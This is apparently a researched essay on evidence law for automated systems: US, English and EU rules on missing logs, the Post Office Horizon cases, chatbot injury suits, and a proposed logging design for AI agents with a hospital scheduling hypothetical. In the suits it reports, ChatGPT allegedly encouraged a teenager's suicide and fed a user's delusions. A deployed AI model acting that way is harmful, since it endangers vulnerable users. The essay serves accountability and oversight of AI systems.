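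State courts follow their own rules, and some are less demanding. In 2015 New York's highest court held that a jury may draw an adverse inference against a party that negligently lost evidence if the claimant shows that the evidence was relevant to the claim.

Rule 37(e) does not help a claimant when the system never recorded anything, because the rule applies only to data that existed and was lost. A claimant could argue that leaving out the log was itself a design defect, but would then have to show that the missing log caused the injury, when it only made the crash harder to explain.

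### When the jury can do without an expert

A pistol is not an automated system, but it leaves no record of why it fired, and American judges have recently had to decide what a claimant can do without one. The main ruling is *Slatowski v. Sig Sauer, Inc.* (2025), from the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania.

Keith Slatowski, a federal immigration agent, went to draw his Sig Sauer P320 from its holster at a training session, and it fired a bullet into his hip and out through his thigh. He testified that he had touched only the grip. He theorized that debris or the holster itself had pressed the trigger slightly. Moving the trigger a thirteenth of an inch can release one of the pistol's two internal safeties, and he thought the jolt of drawing had then defeated the other. He argued that a tabbed trigger, which has a small lever in the middle that the shooter must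 press first, would have prevented the accident.

The plaintiff's two experts, a gunsmith and an ergonomics specialist, could explain the mechanism and the alternative design. Their work was reliable on whether the design could cause such an accident, but neither had tested what happens when someone draws the pistol from a holster like his. The trial judge therefore barred them from saying that the design had caused this shot, and the Third Circuit agreed.

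The trial judge had ended the suit, reasoning that a jury could not decide causation without an expert. The appeals court reversed that part. Judge Stephanos Bibas wrote that under Pennsylvania law the test is whether jurors can answer the question from the admissible evidence without speculating. Here the experts would explain the safeties, and the jurors could handle the pistol, the holster and a tabbed trigger. The jurors would mainly have to decide whether Slatowski was telling the truth and remembered correctly.

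Bibas contrasted this with suits in which complex machinery fails and the claimant does not know why, such as when a wheel falls off a truck or a van catches fire. Those claimants need an expert on causation. Most failures of automated systems resemble the van fire more than the pistol case. If the car's driver can say only that the wheel turned, jurors would have to guess why. If an expert explains how the software can mistake tar for paint, and the driver remembers that the swerve began at the tar, the case is more like Slatowski's. Even then, jurors cannot examine software for themselves as they can press a trigger. Mracek, who also sued in Pennsylvania, would probably still lose because he had no expert.

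The law firm Faegre Drinker warned in *Defining the Limits of Lay Testimony in Complicated Products Cases* (2025) that the holding is narrower than the opinion's headings suggest. But another appeals court, the Second Circuit, has since reached the same result under New York law in *Colwell v. Sig Sauer, Inc.* (2026). Michael Colwell, a police sergeant, testified that his P320 went off in its holster while he was reaching across his body for something else. Nobody knew what had moved the trigger. Judge Richard Sullivan dissented because he thought the Colwells had no good evidence that a tabbed trigger would have prevented the shot. The majority replied that tort law does not require certainty about how an accident happened, and cited *res ipsa loquitur* as an illustration without applying it.

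The Second Circuit majority confined the claim to the tabbed trigger. Colwell had also argued that a thumb safety would have prevented the accident, but a thumb safety works only if the officer has switched it on, and Colwell had offered no evidence that he would have done so. The experts in the *Benavides* trial had the same difficulty showing what McGee would have done with a different Autopilot.

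In these cases the claimant's testimony takes the place of the record. In a third P320 suit, the Tenth Circuit ruled for Sig Sauer, largely because the claimant had never clearly testified that he did not touch the trigger. A patient under anaesthetic or a passenger who died cannot give such testimony. The van's driver would have to rely on the testimony of the other car's driver, who has a reason to blame the software.

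### The English presumption that computers work

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Previously, under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone who wanted to use a computer-produced document to prove a fact in a criminal case first had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document's accuracy.

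The Law Commission recommended in 1997 that Parliament repeal section 69 without replacing it. The repeal took effect in 2000 and left the present presumption that the software was working, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). If the opponent shows that it may not have been, the party relying on the output has to prove that it was. Baroness Kidron, who has campaigned against the presumption, told the House of Lords that it also applies in civil cases, as Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill* records.

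Mason, in *The presumption that computers are reliable*, describes the threshold for rebutting that presumption as low in principle. But as Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out, rebutting it is difficult in practice because the necessary evidence is usually inside the computer system, which the other side controls.

The Post Office's accounting system, Horizon, showed how much damage this can do. Horizon, which Fujitsu supplied, kept the accounts of thousands of branches from about 2000. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most of those branches and had to cover any shortfall themselves. Between 1999 and 2015, more than 900 of them were convicted of theft, fraud or false accounting based on Horizon's figures, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

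Seema Misra was one of the sub-postmasters prosecuted on the basis of Horizon data. Before her trial in 2010, her lawyers repeatedly asked for more of that data, but the judge refused to stop the prosecution, and she went to prison while pregnant. The Court of Appeal overturned her conviction in 2021. The Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* notes that sub-postmasters had neither the computing knowledge nor the forensic accounting skills to find a fault themselves.

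A civil court also put the burden of proof on the person running the branch. In 2005 the Post Office sued Lee Castleton for a shortfall of about £26,000 at his branch in Bridlington, and he could not afford a lawyer. In January 2007 the judge held that Castleton had to prove the accounts wrong because he had signed them off, and ordered him to pay the shortfall and the Post Office's costs of about £321,000.

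### What the error logs showed in Bates

About 550 sub-postmasters later sued the Post Office together in *Bates v Post Office*. By sharing the cost, they could hire a software expert, Jason Coyne, and press for records that no single sub-postmaster had obtained. Mr Justice Fraser ruled on Horizon's reliability in December 2019.

The most useful records were Fujitsu's own. Its support staff kept tickets for individual incidents and a Known Error Log, which described faults and how to work around them. The Post Office had resisted disclosing the log. Coyne and the Post Office's expert, Robert Worden, reviewed these records and agreed there was strong evidence of between 12 and 29 separate bugs that had left lasting errors in branch accounts.

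One of the bugs came to light in 2015, when a sub-postmistress in Dalmellington, Scotland, recorded a transfer of £8,000 in cash to a smaller branch. The screen did not clear, so she pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times. The accounts now included £24,000 that did not exist. Fujitsu then searched its data and found 112 such duplicates at 88 branches over about five years.

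The audit data, a full record of the transactions entered at each branch, should have shown who had done what, but the extracts that the Post Office normally used could mislead. At a branch in Lepton in 2012, Horizon automatically reversed a bill payment after a communications failure, and the extract made it look as though the sub-postmaster had reversed it himself. Correcting this took a Fujitsu engineer with access to more detailed data. Fraser also found that Fujitsu's staff could add transactions to a branch's accounts remotely, and that in the older version of Horizon these could appear to come from the sub-postmaster. A log that does not distinguish the system's actions from the user's may be worse than no log, because the court will probably attribute everything to the user.

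Fraser concluded that the version in use until 2010 was "not remotely robust" and that its successor was better but still had significant bugs. He compared the Post Office's denials to maintaining that the earth is flat. The judgment did not establish that a bug had caused any particular claimant's shortfall. The parties settled for £57.75 million, most of which went on legal costs and funding. In May 2024, Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions.

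It is debatable whether the presumption was the main cause of the harm. If the Post Office had disclosed the Known Error Log to Misra's lawyers, they could have easily rebutted the presumption. That suggests better disclosure would have prevented most of the harm without changing the presumption. But lawyers who cannot yet point to a fault may struggle to justify requesting the error log. *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (Institute of Advanced Legal Studies, 2020) objects that judges often refuse such requests when computer evidence is in dispute.

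### Reform in England

The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption that computers work correctly between January and April 2025, but only for criminal cases. It proposed to change the rule for output that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, but not for material that a device merely captures, such as photographs and breathalyser readings. It feared that a broader change would slow down routine prosecutions. A car's log would contain both kinds of material, since speed readings seem to be captured data and the label "lane marking" is generated by software.

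In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed bringing back section 69, and in March she proposed a milder version. That version, printed in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), would have abolished the presumption and admitted disputed computer evidence only if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew the amendment after discussions with the minister, who preferred to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules. The next changes to those rules, in the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), include nothing on computer evidence.

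Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing supporter of the sub-postmasters, asked in the same debate for matching changes to the civil rules. Unless those rules change, a carmaker defending an injury suit can still rely on the presumption when its log shows the driver turning the wheel, and the claimant has to find a reason to doubt the log.

The presumption is of little use to a company that has no output to offer, and English judges can then apply the principle in *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010). A ship's cook had lost some of his hearing, and his employer had never measured the noise on board, although it had a duty to do so. The Court of Appeal held that a defendant whose breach of duty has deprived the claimant of evidence runs the risk of adverse findings, and that the judge should view the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. Unlike Rule 37(e), the *Keefe*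 principle covers a record that never existed, but only if the defendant had a duty to make it.

### Disclosure and presumptions in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* does the most to help claimants. It replaces a 1985 directive on defective products and expressly treats software as a product. The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. According to the law firm CMS, many respondents to the consultation before the reform called that burden an obstacle. Articles 9 and 10 are meant to ease it.

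Many European countries have no equivalent of American discovery, so a claimant there could seldom see a maker's internal documents. Under Article 9 of the directive, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can have the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The defendant can obtain evidence from the claimant too. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also require a party to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters when the evidence is a large volume of sensor readings.

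Article 10 then provides for several presumptions. The court must presume that the product was defective if any one of these conditions is met:

- the defendant failed to disclose evidence that the court ordered it to disclose
- the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of harm the claimant suffered
- an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances caused the damage.

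The directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, give an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction. They also extend the condition about safety requirements to products that lack the legally required means to log their operation. The EU AI Act requires such means for some systems.

Once the claimant has established a defect, the court separately presumes that the defect caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect.

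Article 10(4) is the broadest provision. It applies when the claimant, even after disclosure, faces excessive difficulties in proving the defect, the causal link or both, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity. If the claimant shows that the unproved element is likely, the court must presume it. According to the recitals, a claimant who would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system may face such difficulties.

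The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions, for example with tests showing that the product was sound or evidence that something else caused the harm. But the defendant has to persuade the court, and loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

The word "likely" in Article 10(4) could cause trouble because national standards of proof differ. Irish courts already decide civil cases on what is more likely than not, so if "likely" means the same thing, the article adds little there. It would be a considerable change in Germany, where judges normally have to be close to certain of a fact.

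One precedent for the presumptions is a 2015 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, described in Mondaq's *Defective by design*. It allowed courts to treat every pacemaker in a group with an abnormally high failure rate as defective, without proof that the claimant's own device was faulty. That reasoning suits software well, because all copies of one version share the same errors.

According to Mondaq's *Radical changes to Europe's product liability rules adopted*, member states have until December 9, 2026, to write the directive into national law, and it covers only products placed on the market or put into service after that date. A car that reached the market in November 2026 stays under the old rules even if it crashes in 2035. The first judgments on Article 10 are probably years away.

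A companion proposal, the *EU AI Liability Directive* of 2022, would have covered claims based on fault, including claims against a business that used an AI system but did not make it. It would have let courts order the disclosure and preservation of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some circumstances, presume that the defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A patient who blames a hospital for using an AI system badly therefore depends on national law.

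### The same crash under three sets of rules

Suppose the carmaker in the hypothetical crash did not design its steering software to keep a log, and no law required one. The event data recorder shows only that the wheel turned. The car's driver swears she did not turn it, and an expert for the injured van driver can explain how the software might mistake a strip of tar for a lane marking.

In the United States, Rule 37(e) does not apply because the maker lost no data. The van's driver would have a stronger case under the malfunction doctrine than under *res ipsa loquitur*, provided he can address the other likely causes. In a state that follows the reasoning in *Slatowski*, his testimony and the expert's explanation might be enough to get the case to a jury, even if the judge bars the expert from saying what caused this crash. The jury could still disbelieve the driver.

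In England, a judge sitting alone would decide whether to believe her. The van's driver would have to prove a defect under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, but not identify the exact fault. In *Ide v ATB Sales* (2008), the Court of Appeal upheld a cyclist's claim over a broken handlebar although nobody had established exactly what was wrong with it. The presumption that computers work should not help the maker, because the driver's account is evidence to the contrary. But the reasoning in *Keefe* would not help the driver, because the maker had no duty to keep a log.

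In an EU country after the directive takes effect, the court could order the maker to disclose its test results, design documents and complaints from other drivers. It could not order the maker to produce a log that does not exist, so the missing log would not count as a failure to disclose. No safety requirement was broken, and the malfunction isn't obvious, because the two sides disagree about whether there was one. The driver would therefore have to rely on Article 10(4). The court could well find that proving what the software did in one unrecorded half-second is excessively difficult. If the driver is credible and the test results show that the software sometimes follows tar, the court could presume both a defect and causation.

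The maker might rebut the presumption by driving a vehicle with the same software over the strip a few hundred times and showing that it never swerved. But it could not easily show that the driver pulled the wheel without a log.

Suppose that, after hearing all the evidence, the judge puts the chance that a defect turned the wheel at 40 percent. The van's driver loses in England, and would lose before a US jury that took the same view. In the EU he might win, if the national court reads "likely" to mean less than "more likely than not".

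The outcomes change if the maker did have a log.

| What happened to the log | US federal courts | England | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker has it but defies an order to disclose it | The judge can treat the disputed fact as proved | The judge can strike out the defence | The court presumes a defect |
| The maker lost it carelessly | Measures to cure the harm, but no instruction to assume the worst | The judge may draw an adverse inference | Unsettled, because a lost log may no longer be "at the disposal" of the maker |
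| The maker wiped it to keep it from the claimant | The judge can tell the jury to assume the worst, or enter judgment | The judge can draw a strong inference or strike out the defence | Also unsettled, though a court would have every reason to presume a defect |

### Manufacturers' objections

Manufacturers and their lawyers have criticised the EU rules most. Taylor Wessing's *Product Liability Directive* points out that nobody knows how serious a failure to disclose must be before a court presumes a defect. One court might overlook a late document while another reverses the burden of proof because of it. The firm adds that a medical company would then find it particularly difficult to explain why a complex product has no defect. This complaint is fair and will remain so until the Court of Justice has ruled on a few cases.

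The directive's response to the complaint about proving a negative, quoted by the National Law Review, is that manufacturers "have expert knowledge and are better informed than the injured person". A manufacturer can rerun its own software, consult the people who wrote it and decide in advance what the product will record. This argument is persuasive for a carmaker but less so for a small firm that built its product around another company's AI model and knows little about how it works.

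Another worry is that Article 10(4) could become the normal rule for software, since nearly every program is complex to an outsider. The claimant must still show that a defect is likely, and the defendant can dispute that the difficulty of proof is excessive. These conditions give defendants some protection, but how much depends on how courts interpret "likely". If courts accept a low probability, a maker of sound software will sometimes pay for a driver's mistake and pass the cost on to its customers.

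Disclosure carries risks too. A competitor could use a weak claim to look for trade secrets, and a claimant's lawyers could demand documents in the hope of a settlement. Judges have ways to limit these risks, such as the private hearings about B2C2's code and the secure room for Toyota's, though these measures hinder the experts' work somewhat.

In England the main objection has come from the government, which worries about the number of routine cases in which someone relies on computer evidence. Lord Arbuthnot replied that France, Germany and India require more proof of reliability than England does, and that their criminal courts "have not ground to a halt", as Parallel Parliament records. The comparison is helpful but inexact, because those countries organise their trials differently.

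Companies can also argue that they have good reasons to keep few logs, since logs cost money, take up storage and record people's movements. Those reasons are sound for a doorbell but harder to accept for a machine that steers a car. The rules on missing records affect this choice. Under Rule 37(e), a maker that keeps a detailed log takes on a duty to preserve it and risks sanctions for erasing it, while a maker that records nothing avoids both. But under Article 10(4), a maker without a log may lack the best evidence for rebutting a presumption.

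## What an AI agent would have to record

Companies that run AI chatbots usually have plenty of records, because the service saves conversations so that users can return to them. OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, stores tens of billions of conversations in the ordinary course of business, according to the law firm Pearl Cohen. In the first injury suits over language models, the programs that generate a chatbot's replies, the two sides have therefore argued less about what the system wrote than about why it wrote it, whether it caused the harm and who may read the record.

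### The first suits over chatbots

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of talking to ChatGPT about his distress. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him and helped him plan his death. Their *First Amended Complaint* (Edelson, Wade-Scott and colleagues, 2025) states that OpenAI's role would have stayed hidden if the family had not searched his devices.

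The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* also describes the company's internal data. It alleges that OpenAI's moderation system, which scores messages for dangerous content, flagged 377 of Adam Raine's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, and gave the last image he sent a score of zero. OpenAI also offers a moderation tool to outside developers, so anyone with the messages can score them later. Those scores would show that the software could detect the danger, but only the company's log can show what its systems calculated at the time and whether they alerted anyone.

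Raine's parents also rely on the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. They allege that the company weakened the rules on self-harm in May 2024 and again in February 2025. The published rules are evidence about the model's design, but they do not show the exact instructions the model received on a particular night.

OpenAI uses the same conversations in its defence. It told the court that a full reading of them showed ChatGPT had not caused the death, and that it had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI accuses the parents of quoting the chats selectively. The company filed the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

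With a full transcript, it can take much less time to establish what the chatbot wrote than it took the families in *Benavides* to learn what the car had detected. But the 377 flags and the 100 suggestions to seek help can't show what Raine would have done if the chatbot had answered differently.

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months on Character.AI, an app in which users talk to AI characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. In May 2025 a judge in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* go ahead, assuming for the moment that the facts in the complaint were true. The court's *Order* (2025) reproduces several of his conversations.

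Megan Garcia told a Senate subcommittee that her lawyers had reviewed her son's last messages, but that she could not see them because the company claimed them as trade secrets (Garcia, *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, 2025). In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle, before any jury could consider whether the chatbot's replies had caused the death. The court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The agreement in principle also covered several other suits (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026).

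Sometimes the injured person never used the system. In Connecticut, a man killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Fortune (2025) reports that her estate is suing OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT intensified his delusions about her. The conversations were in his account, and the estate complained that OpenAI would not give it the full history.

In another suit, a woman suing as Jane Doe alleges that OpenAI failed to protect her from a stalker. According to her complaint, as described in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, the company deactivated his account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, but employees then restored it. Her claim depends heavily on internal records of the automatic flag and the human decision to override it.

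These suits are still at an early stage. In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated the Raine case with 11 others and barred new discovery motions until a coordinating judge took over (*Order Re*, 2026). The lawyers who had asked for coordination expected discovery to involve terabytes of data. By August the court was still appointing the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed their own suits against OpenAI in October.

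### Eight records for an agent's log

An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that uses tools such as browsers, databases and payment systems to carry out tasks in several steps. Its conversation with the user may be only a small part of what it did. If an agent books a flight for the wrong day, the cause could be the user's request, the airline's website or the model's misreading of either.

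The problems that courts met in earlier cases suggest eight things to record:

- The model's exact version and settings. The complaint in *Raine* quotes OpenAI's admission that the model he used, GPT-4o, had become "overly supportive". But OpenAI wrote that about an update it released two weeks after he died. Several versions shared the name, so the name alone does not show which evidence about the model applies.
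- The instructions in force at the time, including the developer's, the customer's and the user's. In the B2C2 case, the history of changes to one price was the best written evidence of what the programmer had intended.
- The inputs exactly as the agent received them. The Air France flight recorder saved the speed on one pilot's display while the other pilot was flying. A patient's file as it stands today may likewise differ from what an agent read last month. A language model's inputs also include documents it looked up and facts saved from earlier conversations.
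- Tool calls and their results. A tool call is a request from the model to another program, such as a request to cancel a booking. Mizuho sent a cancellation that the stock exchange's system never carried out, so the log needs both the request and the reply.
- Permissions, meaning what the agent could do at that moment and who had authorised it. Quoine's exchange spent bitcoin that its customer did not have because the designers had forgotten to check the balance. A list of permissions separates an agent that broke its limits from one whose owner had set none.
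- Human approvals and overrides, with a copy of what the person saw. The Post Office's Horizon extracts made an automatic reversal look like a sub-postmaster's own act. An approval also proves little about human judgement if the screen left out the important fact.
- The results of safety filters, including checks that found nothing. Tesla's data showed that the collision warning and the emergency brake had not activated, but not why.
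- Times from synchronised clocks. An agent's steps may run on several companies' computers. If their clocks differ by a few seconds, an approval can appear to come after the action it authorised.

Every entry also needs a number that ties it to one task, since a server may handle thousands of tasks at once. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and the log should keep that text too, even though it may not match the process that produced the action.

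### An agent cancels an urgent scan

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to rearrange appointments. A man with cancer develops weakness in his legs, and his doctor orders an urgent MRI scan in case a tumour is pressing on his spinal cord. The hospital schedules it for 5:30 on Tuesday afternoon. At 4:10 that day, one of the hospital's scanners breaks down, and the agent has to fit the remaining patients into fewer slots. It moves his scan to Friday. By Thursday he cannot walk, and surgery does not restore the use of his legs.

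A full log might look like this.

| Record | What it contains | Question it helps with | What the court loses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | The version that ran on Tuesday | Why did it do it? | Experts may test a newer version that behaves differently |
| Instructions | The hospital's rule to move routine scans first | Why did it do it? | Nobody can separate the hospital's rule from the model's own choice |
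| Inputs | An order with "urgent" in the doctor's note but "routine" in the priority field | Why did it do it? | If staff later correct the field, the agent seems to have ignored a clear order |
| Tool calls and results | The cancellation and the new booking, both successful | What did it do? | The booking system shows a cancelled scan but perhaps not what cancelled it |
| Permissions | Authority to move any scan once a clerk approves | Why did it do it? | It is unclear whether the hospital had barred the agent from moving urgent scans |
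| Human approval | A clerk's approval of 14 changes after six seconds, on a screen without the doctors' notes | Why did it do it? | The clerk seems either uninvolved or fully informed |
| Safety-filter result | A pass from the check for urgent scans, which read only the priority field | Why did it do it? | Nobody knows whether the check was faulty or absent |
| Times | A message to the ward at 4:13 that nobody opened until Wednesday afternoon | Did that cause the harm? | Nobody can work out how long the staff had to reverse the change |

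With the log, the patient could identify more possible defendants. The software that links the doctors' system to the booking system inserted the word "routine", as it does whenever it does not recognise a code. The patient could sue that software's supplier, or the hospital for approving changes on such a poor screen. The agent's maker would still have to explain why the agent, which can read a doctor's note, did not act on the word "urgent".

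If the hospital had kept only the booking system's history, that history would show that a program cancelled the scan at 4:12. The hospital could blame the model, its maker could blame the hospital's data, and the patient would need an expert to decide between the two explanations with very little evidence.

Even the full log does not show why the model gave the priority field more weight than the note. It also cannot show whether a scan on Tuesday would have saved the patient's legs, which depends on how far the damage had already gone and how soon a surgeon could have operated. The patient would need a doctor's testimony on that, as Mracek did after the robot failed.

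### How much storage a log needs

If an agent takes 50 steps to complete a task and each step adds 40 kilobytes to the log (about 6,500 words of plain text), each task produces 2 megabytes. A hospital group that runs 10,000 tasks a day would produce 20 gigabytes of logs a day, or about 3.7 terabytes in six months, which fits on a single hard drive. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, storing those six months of logs in the cloud would cost about $73 a month.

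The estimate depends on whether the log saves repeated text more than once. At every step, an agent typically sends the model everything that has happened so far. If the log saved all of this each time, the first step would take 40 kilobytes, the second 80 and the last 2,000, for a total of 51 megabytes a task. Six months would then need about 93 terabytes. A better design saves each piece of text once and refers back to it. Large files such as scans can stay in the hospital's archive, as long as any change to them would be detected.

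Six months is short for an injury claim, because the EU's new product liability directive generally gives a claimant three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The right to sue usually expires ten years after the product reached the market. Three years of logs would take about 22 terabytes and ten years about 73, and storing even the larger amount would still cost under $1,500 a month at the same price.

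A cheaper policy, like Germany's for automated cars, would keep logs for six months, or for three years if staff report an incident. That would preserve the logs for the man who lost the use of his legs within days, but not for a patient whose cancelled scan leads to a late cancer diagnosis the following year.

### Detecting changes to a log

The company that keeps a log often has the most to lose from it, so the other side will want proof that nobody has edited it. A hash chain can provide some proof. It uses a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short string of characters. The same data always produces the same string, but changing one letter produces a completely different one, and the function is designed to make it impractical to find other data that produces the same string.

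In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers both the entry and the hash before it. If *eₙ* is the *n*th entry and *H* is the hash function, then *hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)*. Suppose the twelfth entry in the hospital's log is the scan order, and somebody later changes "urgent" to "routine" in the doctor's note in that entry. An expert who recalculates the chain will find that the twelfth hash and every later one differ from the recorded hashes, and can identify the twelfth entry as the first one altered.

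An insider with full control of the log could change the entry and then recalculate every later hash. To prevent this, the hospital can send its newest hash to an outside party every minute or so. The insider would then have to change that party's copy too. The hash is only 32 bytes long in the common SHA-256 version and does not reveal the patient's details.

Nobody can recover a deleted log from its hash, so an insurer, a regulator or a specialist company has to hold a full copy, which the hospital can encrypt so that the holder cannot read it. Partial copies may already exist, because the booking system and the company that runs the model each keep their own records in the ordinary course of business. An expert can compare these records, much as one can compare traders' records with an exchange's.

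The chain also does not show that the entries were accurate or complete when written. If the software leaves out the clerk's approval, the chain will still be valid. The main way to find such omissions is to compare the log with other companies' records.

### Rerunning a language model

Experts could rerun B2C2's trading program because it was deterministic. A language model usually picks each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers. An operator can switch the randomness off, but the answers may still differ.

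Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab tested this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025. He gave a large open model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times with randomness turned off and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City", and the responses diverged further after that.

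The cause was rounding. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the group affects the order. Usually this makes no difference, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks. When He rewrote the calculations so that the order no longer depended on the group's size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In one speed test, the rewritten version took about 60 percent longer. A hospital might accept the delay for a few important decisions, but a company serving millions of people probably would not.

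To rerun the agent, an outside expert needs access to the same model, and companies often withdraw old ones. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so an expert can no longer test it there. The expert also has to give the agent the saved replies from its tools, because the live booking system will have different free slots by then.

An inexact rerun can still be useful if the expert repeats it. Suppose she replays Tuesday's inputs 200 times and the agent moves the urgent scan 150 times. If she then changes the priority field to "urgent" and the agent moves the scan only twice, that is strong evidence that the field mattered. It also gives a judge a test and an error rate to consider under Rule 702. The reruns cannot prove what happened on Tuesday, so the log of the actual output is still necessary.

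### Finding the step that went wrong

Somebody still has to find the important entry in a log that may run to hundreds of pages. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Shaokun Zhang, Ming Yin and colleagues tested whether language models could do this. They collected logs of failed tasks from 127 systems in which several agents work together, and had people mark the agent responsible and the decisive step, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This definition is close to the usual legal test for causation, which is whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct.

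The best method in that study named the right agent 53.5 percent of the time but the right step only 14.2 percent. In *TRAIL*, also from 2025, Darshan Deshpande and colleagues at Patronus AI tested models on 148 agent logs in which people had marked 841 errors. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11 percent at giving both the location and the type of each error.

Researchers have since tried giving the model more structure. In *AgentRx* (2026), Shraddha Barke and colleagues at Microsoft collected 115 failed runs. Their method works out rules that a correct run should follow, checks each step against them, and gives a language model the list of violations to use in finding the critical failure. It located that failure more accurately than asking a model to read the log.

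The models in the 2025 studies are now old, and current ones would probably do better. A more lasting difficulty is that correcting any one of several steps might have prevented the failure. In the hospital example, the correct priority code, a better safety check or a more careful clerk would each have been enough to save the appointment. Zhang and colleagues define the earliest of these mistakes as decisive, but a court can hold several parties responsible for the same injury. An automatic search can therefore help an expert decide where to look, but it should not be used to determine who is liable.

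### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (Article 12). The log must cover events that help identify risks and major modifications, and that let the maker and the user monitor how the system operates.

Article 12 lists those events only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. There the log must cover at least the start and end of each use, the database that the system searched, the input that led to a match and the people who checked the result. A maker of a hospital agent could record far less than the eight items above and still argue that it had complied.

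Article 19 requires the provider, which develops the system or has it developed and sells it under its own name, to keep the automatically generated logs it controls. Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise. Neither article requires hash chains or outside copies.

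These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028, for those built into regulated products.

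Until the AI Act's delayed duties begin, a claimant injured by a product that keeps no log can't rely on those duties to have the product presumed defective under the product liability directive.

The duties might not apply to the hospital's agent at all. The Act treats emergency patient triage as high-risk but does not mention ordinary appointment scheduling. The hospital in the example bought the agent as a scheduling tool, but the agent ended up deciding which patients' scans could wait, which looks more like triage than just moving bookings does.

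### Technical standards

Standards could supply the detail that Article 12 leaves out. The main international standard on logging in AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970, sets out common capabilities, requirements and a model for organising logged information, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. A European standard, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight.

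Smith (2026) reported in June, in *Two standards, one architecture*, that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one was out for comment. The German standards body, DIN, already lists the international standard with a 2026 date on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*. Following a standard is normally voluntary, but once the EU formally recognises one for the AI Act, authorities will presume that a system that follows it meets the requirements it covers. An expert could also use a published standard to show a court what a careful maker would have recorded.

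OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, already has a common format for agent logs, with fields for the model's name, tool calls and times. The project advises developers not to capture instructions, messages or model outputs by default, because they may be sensitive and very large. That default is sensible for finding out why a server is slow, but in the hospital example the log would include the time of the cancellation and omit the conflict between "urgent" and "routine".

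### Privacy, cost and the temptation to keep less

Privacy is the best argument against keeping everything. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and affairs, and a court can order the company to hand over any conversations it has kept. News organisations and authors suing OpenAI over copyright obtained an order for 20 million conversations. OpenAI wanted to search for the relevant ones instead, arguing that handing over all 20 million would invade its users' privacy. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order. He relied on the limited size of the sample, the removal of identifying details and an existing order that restricted how the parties could use the logs.

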